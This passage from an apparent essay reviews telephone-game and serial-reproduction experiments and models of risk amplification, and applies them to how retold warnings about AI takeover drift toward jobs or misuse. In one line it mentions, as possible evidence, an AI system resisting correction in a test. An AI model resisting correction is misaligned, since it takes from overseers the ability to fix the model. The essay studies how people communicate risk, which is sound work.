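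The first students in both groups produced fish that averaged about 4.2 cm. By the 18th student, the average was 3.20 cm in the group that had trained on narrower fish and 3.68 cm in the other. This difference is in the direction of their training, as the theory predicts.

But both averages were below the widths the students had learned. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expected fish to be narrow. To check, they ran an experiment without training, in which each student unknowingly reproduced their own earlier fish. The chains settled at an average width of 3.54 cm. This could explain the result for the group that trained on wider fish, since their average of 3.68 cm lies between 3.54 cm and the 4.72 cm they had learned. It can't fully explain the other group's result, because their average of 3.20 cm is below both 3.54 cm and the 3.66 cm they had learned.

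Something else may have made people draw the fish slightly too narrow each time. A small bias in the same direction at every step moves the end point away from what people expect, and a preference for bad news could do the same to a warning. If λ is 0.5 and each listener adds 3 points of alarm, the chain settles 6 points above what listeners expect.

In another experiment, students learned about red fish and blue fish with different average widths. When they could see the colours, 34 of 35 students ended up with two clusters of widths. When all the fish were grey, 18 of 34 still did. A chain can therefore settle on several common answers rather than their average. If listeners expect some warnings to be about jobs and others to be about misuse, a takeover argument could turn into either kind of warning.

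In the experiments where students reproduced their own fish, the researchers excluded anyone whose chains hadn't converged. The results therefore show where chains settle but are weaker evidence of how reliably they settle.

In *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) tested how quickly convergence happens. In training, participants saw a horizontal bar, guessed the matching height on a vertical slider and then saw the right answer. For the first person in each chain, longer bars meant lower answers, a rule people find much harder to learn than its opposite. After training, each participant gave 40 answers without feedback, and the next person trained on a selection of those answers.

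In five chains, each person learned from just four examples. All five chains switched to the easier rule, the fastest at the first learner and the slowest at the tenth. In ten other chains, each person trained on 40 examples, and only four chains switched within 11 people. Five of these ten chains used 40 different examples, and the other five repeated four examples ten times each. Two chains switched in each group, so repetition seemed to preserve the original rule as well as variety did, although five chains per group are too few to rule out a modest difference.

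The effect of extra examples fits the formula. If a listener receives m separate pieces of evidence, λ becomes 1 / (1 + σₓ²/(mσ₀²)), which gets closer to 1 as m grows. A takeover argument should therefore change more slowly when someone explains it several times than when they mention it once.

The same researchers had earlier run 32 chains of the bar task from four different starting patterns, including a U-shaped curve and a random scatter. Griffiths and colleagues report that 28 chains ended with the rule that longer bars mean higher answers. In one typical chain, the first person saw the opposite rule, but the people at the end were confidently producing the easy one. Three of the other four chains ended with longer bars meaning lower answers, so chains can sometimes end with a less expected pattern.

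The 2013 chains usually switched abruptly from one rule to the other, without passing through flatter and flatter lines. A takeover argument might change subject just as abruptly, with one person hearing about machines that escape control and the next talking about job losses.

### Whether arguments behave like fish

Fish widths and sloping lines are far simpler than arguments. Xu and Griffiths acknowledge this limit and say they chose simple material so they could make precise predictions. Their mathematics covers any kind of message, but it applies only to people who meet its assumptions.

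With richer material, it is hard to know the prior in advance. For example, English speakers dropped the ghosts from Bartlett's folk tale, which fits the theory if they hadn't expected ghosts. But if researchers infer people's expectations from where the chain ended, the theory can't fail. A fair test with a takeover argument would first ask a separate group what they expect to hear about AI, then use their answers to predict the end of the chain.

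Unlike a fish, an argument contains reasons, which can make it harder to misunderstand. "AI could take control" is easy to mistake for a remark about jobs, but a full explanation of why developers can't check what goals a system has learned is much harder to mistake for one. In the two-claim example, a good explanation is like raising accuracy from 80% to 95%. Among listeners who sample, this raises the chance that the last listener infers the takeover claim after two retellings from 13% to 43%.

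This protection lasts only as long as people keep repeating the reasons. Without them, later listeners have little to weigh against what they already believe, so the argument could stay much the same for a few retellings and then change quickly.

The length of real chains also matters. Convergence to the prior is a long-run result, so someone two steps away from a clear, well-explained argument may still hear most of it. People can also go back to the original article, which starts a new chain.

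### When people also learn from events

People learn about AI from news of products, layoffs and accidents as well as from each other. Perfors and Navarro (2014) show in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* that this kind of outside information can move the end point of repeated transmission away from learners' prior expectations.

Griffiths and Kalish assumed that a learner's hypotheses concern only how people talk about events, not which events are likely. Under that assumption, seeing an event without hearing anyone describe it gives a learner no reason to change their mind. That is a strange assumption for claims about AI. Layoffs are more likely if AI is about to replace many workers, so someone who sees a wave of layoffs should take the claim that AI will replace workers more seriously.

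In an earlier version of the work, Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped the assumption and derived a new end point:

π(h) ≈ Σₓ P(h | x) Q(x)

Here x is the set of events that a learner sees (no longer a level of alarm), and Q(x) is how often the world produces that set. P(h | x) is how much a learner believes claim h after seeing the events but before hearing what anyone says about them. The chain therefore ends near the average belief of people who have seen events for themselves. The result is approximate because it requires each learner to see a fairly typical sample of events. If learners see no events, the chain ends at the prior again.

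They tested this with made-up words for squares that differed in size and shade. In one version, the squares were either small or large. In another, they were either dark or light, and in a third they varied evenly in both size and shade. Each version had two chains of 20 people, and the first person in each chain learned 36 random words, one for every square. Later participants used far fewer words. Where the squares fell into two sizes, both chains ended with words that mostly distinguished size, and where they fell into two shades, the words mostly distinguished shade.

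Perfors and Navarro scored how closely the final vocabularies matched a perfect division by size or by shade, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The vocabularies for squares in two sizes scored 0.70 for size and 0.08 for shade, while those for squares in two shades scored 0.07 for size and 0.70 for shade. When the squares varied evenly, both scores were close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that two chains per version is a small sample. But the participants presumably had similar expectations in all three versions, so a shared prior can't easily explain the difference.

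News events can also change the result in the two-claim example. Suppose every listener sees news that is three times as likely if the takeover claim is right as if the jobs claim is right. Their odds on takeover rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and a chain of listeners who sample ends at 25% for takeover instead of 10%. If the news favours the jobs claim by the same factor, the chain ends below 4%.

Most people's everyday experience probably supports familiar worries about AI more than fears of a takeover. A listener may know somebody who has lost work to AI or received a convincing fake message. Evidence that AI could take over has to be indirect, such as a system resisting correction in a test. People who follow AI research closely will see more of that evidence than others, so the same original message could end up different after being retold in each group.

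## Is amplification only convergence among people who are already worried?

When a message is less alarming than what listeners already believe, negativity bias and convergence toward the listeners' prior both predict that retelling will make it more alarming. An experimenter therefore can't tell which of the two is responsible without knowing how worried people were at the start. Moussaïd and colleagues measured this initial worry in their chains about triclosan. They then built a model in which messages grow more alarming even though none of the simulated people prefer bad news.

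### Conversations about triclosan

The researchers ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people in April 2013, and analysed at most the first ten people in each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles from the first page of Google results for "triclosan". The articles gave differing views of its uses and suspected side effects. A second person then came in, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The first person left, a third came in, and the second told the third about triclosan.

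The researchers sorted what people mentioned into 61 units of information, such as the claim that triclosan causes heart disease in mice. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 units. Thirteen reached the second conversation and only three reached the last, all distorted. People also introduced seven new units, two of which lasted.

Different chains kept different information. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's first message were missing from another chain's first message, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and another on environmental damage. This counts against the idea that retelling pulls content toward shared expectations, which should make chains more alike. But only one participant had heard of triclosan, and that person couldn't answer basic questions about it, so participants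 had few shared expectations about its details. Their views about whether chemicals are dangerous could still affect the tone.

Two coders marked the tone of each sentence from the person passing on the information as negative, positive or neutral. Positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, the number of positive statements had fallen to about 11% of its starting level by the tenth position, and the number of negative statements to about 24%, so the ratio of negative to positive statements had more than doubled.

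### How speakers tilted the message

For each speaker, the researchers divided the number of negative statements passed on by the number received, and did the same for positive statements. Someone who hears ten of each and passes on eight negative and four positive has ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, which means they tilted the message toward alarm. Most participants tilted it this way, while others kept the balance or tilted it toward reassurance.

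The direction depended partly on the speaker's own view. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to keep relatively more of the negative statements, but the correlation was weak (0.25), with concern accounting for only about 6% of the variation in tilt. The researchers measured this concern after the experiment, when the conversations had already influenced it. The timing probably doesn't explain the result, though, because Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) found a similar correlation (0.29) in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, where they measured concern before participants read anything.

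Listeners' concern also moved by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 ("not dangerous at all") to 1 ("extremely dangerous"), usually toward the level expressed in the message. The correlation between this change and the gap between the message's level and the listener's starting concern was 0.55.

Some of that correlation arises because both quantities subtract the same starting concern. If someone carelessly marks the scale too low at the start, they will probably mark it higher the second time whatever they hear. The message also looks more negative next to the low mark, so the correction will look like influence. The message's real influence is therefore probably smaller than it appears from the data.

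### A model with no preference for bad news

In the model of Moussaïd and colleagues, each person first adjusts their concern to the message:

new concern = old concern + s × (message signal − old concern)

The influence factor s is 0 if people ignore the message and 1 if they adopt its view completely. The researchers estimated it at about 0.45. If someone with a concern of 0.65 hears a message in which 85% of the positive and negative statements are negative, their concern rises to 0.65 + 0.45 × (0.85 − 0.65), or 0.74.

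The person then changes the message before passing it on. If their new concern is c, they add one negative statement with probability c and otherwise remove one. For positive statements the probabilities are reversed, so a worried speaker will usually remove one. (A preprint of the paper prints this rule the wrong way round, with worried speakers adding positive statements. That version would make messages milder among worried people, which is the opposite of what the researchers' simulations produced.)

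The rule is symmetric, so a speaker with a concern of 0.7 favours negative statements exactly as much as a speaker with a concern of 0.3 favours positive ones. The messages become more alarming because the simulated people, like the real participants, start out fairly worried, with a mean concern of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

Suppose that everyone in a chain starts at 0.65 and that the seed has ten positive and ten negative statements. The first listener's concern falls to 0.58, because the message is milder than their own view. But 0.58 is still above one half, so they are more likely to add a negative statement than to remove one. Ignoring random variation, the signal creeps up from 0.50 to 0.51 after one retelling and to 0.60 after ten. *A balanced message grows more alarming when worried people retell it, even if none of them finds bad news easier to remember or believe.*

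The simulated chains resembled the real ones. At the tenth position, Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in how negative the messages were (p = 0.57) or how concerned people were (p = 0.08). But only ten of the 15 chains had at least ten people, and such a small sample would reveal only a large difference.

The model also leaves out the constant of −0.14 in the line the researchers fitted to participants' changes in concern. With that constant, someone who heard a message that matched their starting view would typically have become less concerned. Including it in the model would drop the first listener's concern in the example to 0.44, and the balanced message would become milder. But the constant is hard to interpret because participants didn't know about triclosan, so the researchers had measured their starting concern by asking about chemicals in food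 and cosmetics. People may have found triclosan less worrying than chemicals in general.

### Why simulated messages go beyond the group's view

In the example, the signal reaches the group's starting concern of 0.65 after about 14 retellings and then keeps rising, whereas convergence to the prior would have stopped there. After about 30 retellings, no positive statements remain, and each new listener, who also starts at 0.65, ends up at 0.81.

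The difference comes from whether the speaker's changes depend on how alarming the message already is. In the formula Xu and Griffiths used for memory, a listener tones down a message that is more alarming than they expected. In the triclosan model, whether a speaker adds bad news depends instead on whether their concern is above one half, so someone with a concern of 0.65 who hears a message that is 90% negative will usually make it more negative.

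Real speakers may not follow the simulated rule. Moussaïd and colleagues write that their participants altered the signal "to make it closer to their initial judgment", and if people do that, the message should stop shifting once it matches the group's view. The researchers say they chose the simulated rule for simplicity. The human chains were also too short to test its most striking consequence, that almost every message becomes strongly negative or strongly positive after 50 retellings.

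Under the simulated rule with s = 0.5, a message tends to grow more alarming when its signal and the group's starting concern add up to more than 1, and milder when they add up to less. A reassuring message that is only 40% negative will therefore tend to grow more alarming among people whose starting concern is 0.7, and can strengthen the fears it was meant to reduce.

Near the tipping point, the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a balanced message enters a group whose concern is exactly 0.5, and the first speaker happens to add a negative statement and drop a positive one. The signal rises to 0.55 and the next listener's concern to 0.525, which makes that listener slightly more likely to add another negative statement. In other chains, the first change goes the other way. Many chains end up at one extreme or the other, although the average across chains stays at 0.5. Something similar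 may happen with people. *What People Tell Other People About New Technologies* (Hoeken and Strick, 2021) describes an experiment by Coronel and colleagues in which participants retold a media message containing two opposing perspectives, and only one survived.

A single chain of retellings can turn alarming even if its members had no tendency toward alarm. The average across chains is a better guide to whether people have that tendency than the dramatic cases are.

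### Adding a push toward alarm

People might be drawn toward what they expect and also prefer bad news. To see how the two would combine, take Xu and Griffiths's formula for one retelling and add a constant amount of alarm, b:

next level of alarm = (1 − λ)μ₀ + λx + b

As before, x is how alarming the message is, μ₀ is what listeners expect on average, and λ is the weight they give to the message. The constant b isn't part of Xu and Griffiths's theory and serves here only as an illustration. If b is zero, the chain converges to the prior. If b is positive, the chain stops changing where the push toward alarm exactly offsets the pull toward μ₀, which is at:

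μ₀ + b/(1 − λ)

A message becomes more alarming at the first retelling only if the push is stronger than the pull:

b > (1 − λ)(x − μ₀)

Suppose listeners expect an alarm level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each retelling adds 0.5. The table shows how the alarm level changes for a seed that starts at 9 and a seed that starts at 5.

| Weight on message (λ) | Seed | After 1 retelling | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | End point |
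|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 7.50 | 6.75 | 6.09 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 5.97 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.10 | 9.19 | 9.41 | 9.65 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5.50 | 5.95 | 7.05 | 8.26 | 10 |

When λ is 0.5, listeners with the same preference for bad news amplify the seed at 5 and attenuate the seed at 9. An experimenter who used only the seed at 5 would report that retelling makes messages more alarming, and one who used only the seed at 9 would report the opposite.

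When λ is 0.9, both messages rise toward the top of the scale, although the push is no stronger than before. Listeners who give more weight to the message correct less of the exaggeration that earlier tellers added, so it accumulates. Explaining a takeover argument clearly helps it keep its subject when it is retold, but also helps small exaggerations persist.

A constant push is a simplification. Pirla (2024), in *A psychological model of collective risk perceptions*, gives optimism and pessimism a separate term in a published model, and there the size of the push varies. People start from p, the average probability that others give to an event, and adjust it:

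estimate = p + θ(1 − p − p^β)

The adjustment grows with θ, which is larger when the others disagree more. For a bad event, a β above 1 represents pessimism, because it gives more weight to probabilities above p. If the average is 30% and θ is 0.2, someone with a β of 1 settles on 38%, and a pessimist with a β of 2 on about 42%. But if the average is 90%, even the pessimist goes down to about 76%, because there is little room above 90% and a lot below it. Pirla found support for the model in an online study of 357 people. If takeover arguments work the same way, even pessimists could make a very alarming one milder.

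### A test with opposed seeds

Both explanations predict that a balanced message will become more alarming among worried listeners, so experiments with worried participants can't show which is right. The triclosan participants were fairly worried on average, and the participants in Jagiello and Hills's nuclear energy chains were probably worried before the experiment started, because nuclear energy is a dread risk.

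It is also hard to be sure that a seed is balanced, because articles can cover both sides and still contain far more bad news than good. Popovic and colleagues coded the triclosan articles for their adapted version of the experiment and found that 81% of the positive and negative statements were negative. If the 2015 articles were similar, those chains began with a message more alarming than the participants' average concern of 0.65. A pull toward expectations alone should then have made the message milder, so the rise would be evidence for negativity bias. This assumes that 0.65 on a scale of concern is equivalent to a message that is 65% negative, which nobody has established.

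A better experiment would give an alarming seed to unworried listeners and a mild seed to worried ones. The table shows what should happen at the first retelling. Its predictions for the triclosan model assume that s is 0.5, that the signal is 0.8 for the alarming seed and 0.2 for the mild one, and that concern is 0.3 among the unworried listeners and 0.7 among the worried ones.

| Explanation | Alarming seed, unworried listeners | Mild seed, worried listeners |
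|---|---|---|
| Pull toward expectations only | Milder | More alarming |
| Pull plus a weak push toward alarm | Milder, by a smaller amount | More alarming, by a larger amount |
| Push strong enough to override expectations | More alarming | More alarming |
| Triclosan model | More alarming | Milder |

Both halves are needed because, in the triclosan model, an alarming message can worry calm listeners enough that they add bad news of their own. A rise in the first half therefore wouldn't prove that people prefer bad news. If people had no such preference, a mild message should calm worried listeners in the same way.

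The experiment could also measure the push, b. Suppose unworried listeners expect an alarm level of 2 and receive a seed at 8, while worried listeners expect 8 and receive a seed at 2. If λ and b are both 0.5, both messages will be at 5.5 after one retelling, a fall of 2.5 for the unworried group and a rise of 3.5 for the worried group. These changes average to a rise of 0.5, which equals b because the pulls toward the two groups' expectations cancel out. They cancel only if both groups give the message the same weight and the researchers have measured expectations accurately. If both groups expected one point more than the researchers thought, the estimate of b would double.

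For a takeover argument, some members of each group could write the warning about AI that they expect to hear. Independent raters could then score these texts, the seeds and the retellings on the same scale of alarm, without knowing which was which. The seeds should not be near either end of the scale, because a message that starts at the top can only become milder.

Worried and unworried people also differ in other ways, such as how much they know about AI. Hoeken and Strick suggest a way to avoid this problem in studies of food technology. They would take a negative description of food irradiation, which many people dislike, and tell half the participants that it describes high-pressure pasteurization, which people tend to like. Everyone would retell the same text, and only their attitude to its subject would differ. But it is hard to see how an experimenter could relabel an argument about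 AI taking control as being about something else.

### What existing experiments suggest

Giese, Neth and colleagues (2019), in *The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers*, came closest to the full test. They screened 1,859 people online and selected 208 who opposed flu vaccination and 221 who supported it. They put these participants into chains of three, some like-minded and some with mixed views. According to the University of Konstanz's account of the study, *Immune to influence*, the researchers also controlled whether the information fitted or contradicted participants' attitudes. They had expected like-minded chains to become more extreme, especially those opposed to vaccination.

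Participants on both sides passed on information that fitted their own attitude to vaccination, and they showed no overall bias against it. Messages changed their views little. In the combined formula, the pull toward expectations was visible and b was close to zero.

But this isn't strong evidence that b is zero for other warnings. The first person in each chain passed on hardly any of the material, which left few statements in which a preference for bad news could appear. Vaccination is also an unusual topic because both sides have something frightening to say. Supporters can warn people about flu, so a preference for bad news wouldn't necessarily favour the opponents.

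Hoeken and Strick avoided that problem in their own experiments by attaching the same three benefits and three risks to both food technologies. In the first experiment, 204 participants, mostly students, mentioned an average of 1.60 risks when the text was about irradiation and 1.07 when it was about pasteurization, but about the same number of benefits for both. Their attitude toward the technology therefore affected how many risks they passed on.

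Participants also mentioned more benefits than risks overall, which seems to count against a general push toward alarm, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers wrote the text. One benefit, that food would keep for longer, was the purpose of the technology, and 86% of messages in the first experiment included it. Participants mentioned the other benefits about as often as the risks (about 43% of the time for each benefit and 44% for each risk), although the benefits came first in the text, which may have made participants more likely to mention them.

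In the second experiment, participants were older on average and were not told to cover both benefits and risks. Only 21% mentioned any risk, and they mentioned risks about equally often for both technologies. Even so, their messages about irradiation were more negative in tone than those about the other technology. These experiments tested only one retelling, so an effect too weak to detect in them could still matter over a long chain of retellings.

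The study by Popovic and colleagues resembles the alarming half of the test, since its participants started with an average concern of only 30 out of 100 and read mostly negative articles. Among participants the researchers hadn't put under stress, negative statements fell slightly as a share of all positive and negative statements, from about 81% in the articles to about 77% in the messages. But participants left out many neutral sentences, so negative statements rose from 36% to 43% of the whole text. That counts as amplification if readers respond to how much of the text is bad news, but not if they respond to the balance between good and bad news. Either way, the drop from 81% to 77% is much too small to suggest a strong pull toward the participants' low starting concern.

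When people have to decide whether to raise an alarm, they can even favour reassurance over warnings. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* reports that participants were more likely to send their neighbours a "safe" signal than a "danger" signal, even when a simulated disaster was coming and one member of the group could have warned the others. False reassurances also spread faster than true warnings. Participants sent ready-made signals, so the experiment, like Acerbi's sharing task, can't show how retelling changes a message. But the result is hard to reconcile with a preference for bad news in every setting.

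## Can the alarm survive while the subject changes?

Someone who hears that AI could permanently take control might tell the next person that terrorists will use AI to wipe out whole cities. This retelling fits both predictions, because it is still frightening and its subject is now misuse, a harm that more people expect to hear about. A preference for bad news and a pull toward listeners' expectations can therefore shape the same message.

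### Four possible outcomes

The table shows when each prediction leads to each combination of alarm and subject.

| Outcome | Does a strong preference for bad news predict it? | When does convergence to the prior predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper, still about takeover | Yes | Listeners expect extreme warnings about takeover |
| Sharper, about another harm | Yes, if the new harm is frightening enough | Listeners expect extreme warnings about misuse |
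| Milder, still about takeover | No | Listeners expect mild warnings about AI being hard to control |
| Milder, about another harm | No | Listeners expect mild warnings about jobs |

The two predictions therefore conflict only when listeners expect something milder than the seed. Even then, an experimenter who measures only average alarm could miss the changes. Suppose the seed scores 6 out of 10 for alarm. If half the chains end with machines killing everyone (9) and half with lost jobs (3), the average is still 6, and retelling appears to have changed nothing. Researchers need to record both alarm and subject for each retelling. Recording the subject takes care, because "AI will kill us all" could mean that a system escaped control or that somebody used it as a weapon.

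Alarm and subject can also change at different speeds. Suppose the original message has an alarm level of 80 out of 100, listeners expect 40, and each retelling closes a tenth of the gap. After five retellings, the level is still about 64. If each listener also has a 30% chance of replacing the takeover claim, and nobody brings it back, only 17% of the chains are still about takeover at that point, and the rest are fairly alarming warnings about something else.

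These numbers are invented, and the calculation rests on the questionable assumption that alarm and subject are independent. Under that assumption, people who leave out the takeover claim still pass on the alarm that came with it.

### Whether a feeling outlasts its cause

Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, tested a similar idea using surprise. They wrote three short stories about people with a problem, such as a student facing a difficult exam, and gave each story seven endings that ranged from predictable to very surprising. Participants retold the stories in 285 chains of three people. The researchers asked them to use their own words and didn't mention surprise in the instructions. Other people rated how surprising each version was, from 0 to 7.

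By the third retelling, the stories had lost 77% of their length and about three-quarters of their details, but they were almost as surprising as the originals. Surprise ratings fell by about 0.35 points, and the drop came at the first retelling. Unsurprising stories also stayed unsurprising. Original and final ratings had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the story.

Much of this is because half of the final retellings kept the ending in full and another 19% kept part of it. The other 31% lost it completely. In one chain, a student called Robert originally found a love letter from his teacher with the exam answers. By the end, he had panicked and stolen the answer sheet. Readers rated the original 6.1 for surprise and the final version 5.9. Retellers had replaced a strange event with a more plausible one and kept nearly all the surprise, much as someone retelling an AI risk argument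 might replace a machine takeover with a terrorist attack.

But that chain is an unusually good example. Most of the surprise disappeared along with the event that caused it, though some remained. When the ending survived, the average ratings for different versions of a story spanned three to five points. Without it, they spanned nearly two points for the story about Robert, one point for another story and about half a point for the third. Breithaupt and colleagues also compared the most and least surprising versions, and found a clear difference for two of the three stories. The correlations were noticeable for two stories as well, but only the story about Robert passed both tests.

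Surprise is also a poor measure of alarm. A larger study, which Breithaupt summarises in *Narrative Retellings Preserve Happiness and Sadness*, comes closer to measuring alarm. It used 97 versions of 15 stories, each about happiness, sadness, embarrassment, disgust or risk, and collected 18,738 retellings. After three retellings, the stories were about 28% of their original length but about as happy or sad as before. Embarrassment kept its average level, although the mild and extreme versions became more alike. Disgust fell quickly. Risk, the closest of the five to alarm, also fell notably.

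*Quantifying the retention of emotions across story retellings* (He, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,728 retellings from the same project with RoBERTa, a language model trained for the study to recognise the five categories and their intensity. The study measured how similar each retelling was to its original, with 1 as the maximum. Between the first and third retellings, similarity fell by 0.07 for disgust and 0.04 for risk, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 for the others. These changes are small, and similarity isn't a direct measure of intensity. Each category also had only three basic stories, so the model could have learned to recognise some categories by topic. The human ratings are better evidence that risk faded.

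The way the stories presented risk may explain the result. In one, a man puts all his savings and a large loan into a start-up. Readers can see the danger, but the man is excited. He et al. suggest that retellers may have lost this gap between the character's feelings and his situation. A takeover argument has no such gap, because the danger is its whole point. They also note that risk increases when researchers prompt people to pay attention to it, and cite the triclosan chains. So risk might fade when it is part of a story and grow when people deliberately pass on a warning.

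### Why the triclosan chains grew apart

The triclosan chains had less and less in common as people retold the message, which seems to count against a pull toward shared expectations.

But convergence to the prior doesn't mean that every chain ends with the same message. It means that, once the seed has lost its influence, the last message in each chain is like a random draw from the prior. How often those draws match depends on how broad the prior is. If listeners consider ten subjects equally likely, two chains will end with the same subject only 10% of the time, although both started with the same seed. If listeners expect jobs with a probability of 60%, misuse with 35% and takeover with 5%, the chance of a match is:

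0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05² ≈ 0.49

A broad prior therefore makes chains from the same seed diverge. The triclosan participants probably had a broad prior, since the chemical was new to almost all of them.

Chains can grow apart and then become more alike. For example, suppose that listeners initially give takeover a 10% chance and jobs a 90% chance, and that the messages they hear are 80% accurate. Each listener then picks a belief at random, according to how probable it is given the message. Two chains that both start with takeover agree 62% of the time after one retelling, 78% after two and 82% in the long run. An experimenter who stopped after one retelling would see agreement fall but miss its partial recovery.

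The triclosan result isn't strong evidence for convergence either, because short messages have less in common by chance. If each message contains k of the 61 possible units of information, chosen at random, the expected share of one message's units missing from another is:

1 − k/61

In the typical chain that Moussaïd and colleagues describe, the first message contained 30 units and the last five. For those lengths, the formula gives 0.51 at the start and 0.92 at the end, close to the observed averages of 0.53 and 0.87. Shortening alone could therefore account for the whole rise, even if every remaining unit had come from the original articles. This check is rough, since some units were surely more popular than others and one chain can't represent all 15.

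A better test would use several seeds. If people have forgotten the seed, chains that began with a takeover argument should end up no more like each other than like chains that began with a warning about jobs. The triclosan chains all began with the same articles, so they can't provide this comparison.

The triclosan chains provide some evidence that tone can outlast content. After the first two positions, each unit of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at the next step, and Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in that chance between kinds of information. The messages still became more negative on average, even as the chains came to stress different dangers. But the chains were still about triclosan, and a change from one side effect to another is much smaller than a change from AI takeover to jobs.

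### Familiar details win, but not at first

Kashima (2000), in *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, wrote a story about a man and a woman who sometimes fit gender stereotypes and sometimes contradicted them. Participants passed it along chains of five people. In some conditions, people early in the chain reproduced more of the unexpected details than the stereotypical ones. Toward the end, the stereotypical details had survived better in every condition. Kashima (2014), in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, reports that the unexpected details had their advantage in the first and second retellings, and compares the final result to Bartlett's result with his folk tale.

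Convergence to the prior explains the end of these chains better than the beginning. In the basic model, every retelling, including the first, moves the message toward what people expect, so unexpected details should never have an advantage. But people may remember these details at first because they stand out, even though that doesn't make them easier to explain to the next person.

Stubbersfield describes a 2006 experiment in which Lyons and Kashima found that stereotypical details had an advantage only when participants were trying to communicate with another person, not when they were just recalling the story. *The maintenance of cultural stereotypes in the conversational retelling of narratives* (Kashima, Lyons and Clark, 2013) reports that unexpected details sometimes attracted more attention in conversation, but people weren't more likely to pass them on. Someone hearing about AI risk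 might likewise ask several questions about machines escaping control, then tell the next person about jobs.

The pattern doesn't depend on one story. *Many mickles make a muckle* reports that stereotypes re-emerged within four retellings when people passed on lists of personality attributes for men and women. If AI arguments behave the same way, a takeover claim could survive one or two retellings but be replaced by familiar worries by the fourth or fifth. An experiment with only two people per chain would then give the wrong impression of later retellings.

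Kashima's story, however, already contained both kinds of detail, so participants only had to remember some better than others. The three-sentence takeover argument doesn't mention jobs, so a listener would have to add them. Robert's stolen answer sheet shows that retellers sometimes invent a more plausible event, but these stereotype experiments don't show how often.

Familiar worries may also be easier to turn into stories about people. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* (Little and Dunstone, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants remembered stories about several people interacting more accurately than stories with one person or none. Stubbersfield cites another in which social information survived retelling better than information about threats. A warning about jobs easily becomes a story about a boss who replaces a worker, whereas the takeover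 argument mentions developers but doesn't show them doing anything to anyone.

Negative information can also disappear when a story is retold. In *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping*, Kashima and Kostopoulos (2004) used a story with positive and negative information about the participants' own group, and the negative information generally dropped out quickly. Participants may have been protecting their group's image, so the result applies less to warnings about machines than to criticism of the people retelling the story.

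### Strange ideas that survive

The best evidence against flattening comes from research on religious ideas and folk tales. Researchers call an idea counterintuitive if it violates a basic assumption about a whole category of things, such as animals or objects. A dog in a wedding dress is odd but not counterintuitive, because it violates no such assumption. *The Memorability of Supernatural Concepts* gives a talking dog and a weeping statue as examples of minimally counterintuitive ideas, which violate only a small number of assumptions. A dog that talks, walks through walls and is in several places at once violates too many to qualify.

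In *Spreading non-natural concepts*, Barrett and Nyhof (2001) asked 48 American students to recall unfamiliar folk tales. The students remembered items that violated intuitive assumptions better than mundane ones. In a second experiment, 52 students passed on a written story, and the counterintuitive items survived better than ordinary or merely bizarre ones. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments with spoken material, and the advantage persisted after three months.

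Norenzayan and colleagues tested how well people remembered lists of ideas, not how they retold them. A week later, people remembered lists with a few counterintuitive ideas among many ordinary ones better than lists that were entirely ordinary or entirely counterintuitive. Teaching slides from the Cultural Evolution Society cite one study that put the best number of counterintuitive elements in a story at one or two, and another that put it at two or three.

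Later work makes the advantage look less reliable. In *Contextualizing counterintuitiveness*, Upal, Gonce and colleagues (2007) argue that an idea's memorability depends on its context. Stubbersfield cites a 2011 study in which counterintuitive ideas had an advantage only if they helped make the text coherent. Breithaupt and colleagues expected moderately surprising stories to survive best but found no such advantage. They measured surprise rather than counterintuitiveness, so this isn't a direct failure to replicate Barrett and Nyhof, but it is evidence against a general preference for moderately strange stories.

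A machine with its own goals could qualify as minimally counterintuitive because it violates one ordinary assumption, that objects don't want anything. It is also an agent, and Stubbersfield cites a 2014 experiment in which violations of cultural expectations were especially memorable when they involved agents. A listener may therefore remember a machine that wants to escape as easily as they would remember a weeping statue.

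The sentence about developers being unable to check a system's goals, by contrast, is a technical claim about training. It doesn't violate a basic assumption about objects, and many listeners will find it hard to follow. Causal explanations like this one may also be fragile. In *The Emotional Rewards of Narratives*, Breithaupt reports that the causal connections in a plot don't tend to keep retellings stable, whereas people's overall emotional assessment of a story survives well.

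The part of the argument most likely to survive is therefore a simple story about a machine that turns against people. Many listeners will associate that story with science fiction films. Stubbersfield points out that counterintuitive ideas don't have to be surprising, and gives the example of a ghost passing through a wall, which is familiar to anyone who knows ghost stories. So a listener might recognise the takeover story immediately and still not take it seriously.

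### The likeliest outcome

The takeover claim will probably survive one or two retellings, partly because the argument is short. When Breithaupt and colleagues repeated their experiment with much shorter stories that focused on the ending, nearly every retelling still contained the ending after three people had passed it on. In the longer stories, more surprising endings were also somewhat more likely to survive.

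After five or more retellings among people who expect familiar worries, the most likely of the four outcomes is a milder message about another harm. The evidence that the subject will change is moderately good, because Kashima and other researchers found that familiar material prevailed in several kinds of message. The evidence that alarm will fall is weaker. It rests mainly on findings that most of the surprise was lost when an ending disappeared and that risk faded in stories. Warnings about triclosan, however, became more negative.

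The next most likely result is probably a more alarming message that is still about takeover, because the machine is both the strangest and the most frightening part of the argument. People who remember the machine have less reason to tone the message down, and people who forget it lose much of what made the message alarming. The message could also become a more alarming warning about terrorists, but only if someone forgot the machine and then replaced it with something equally frightening. Retellings that had lost the takeover claim but were still as alarming as the seed would be good evidence that people make such replacements more often than the surprise experiments suggest.

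## What people already expect from AI, and how takeover messages are received

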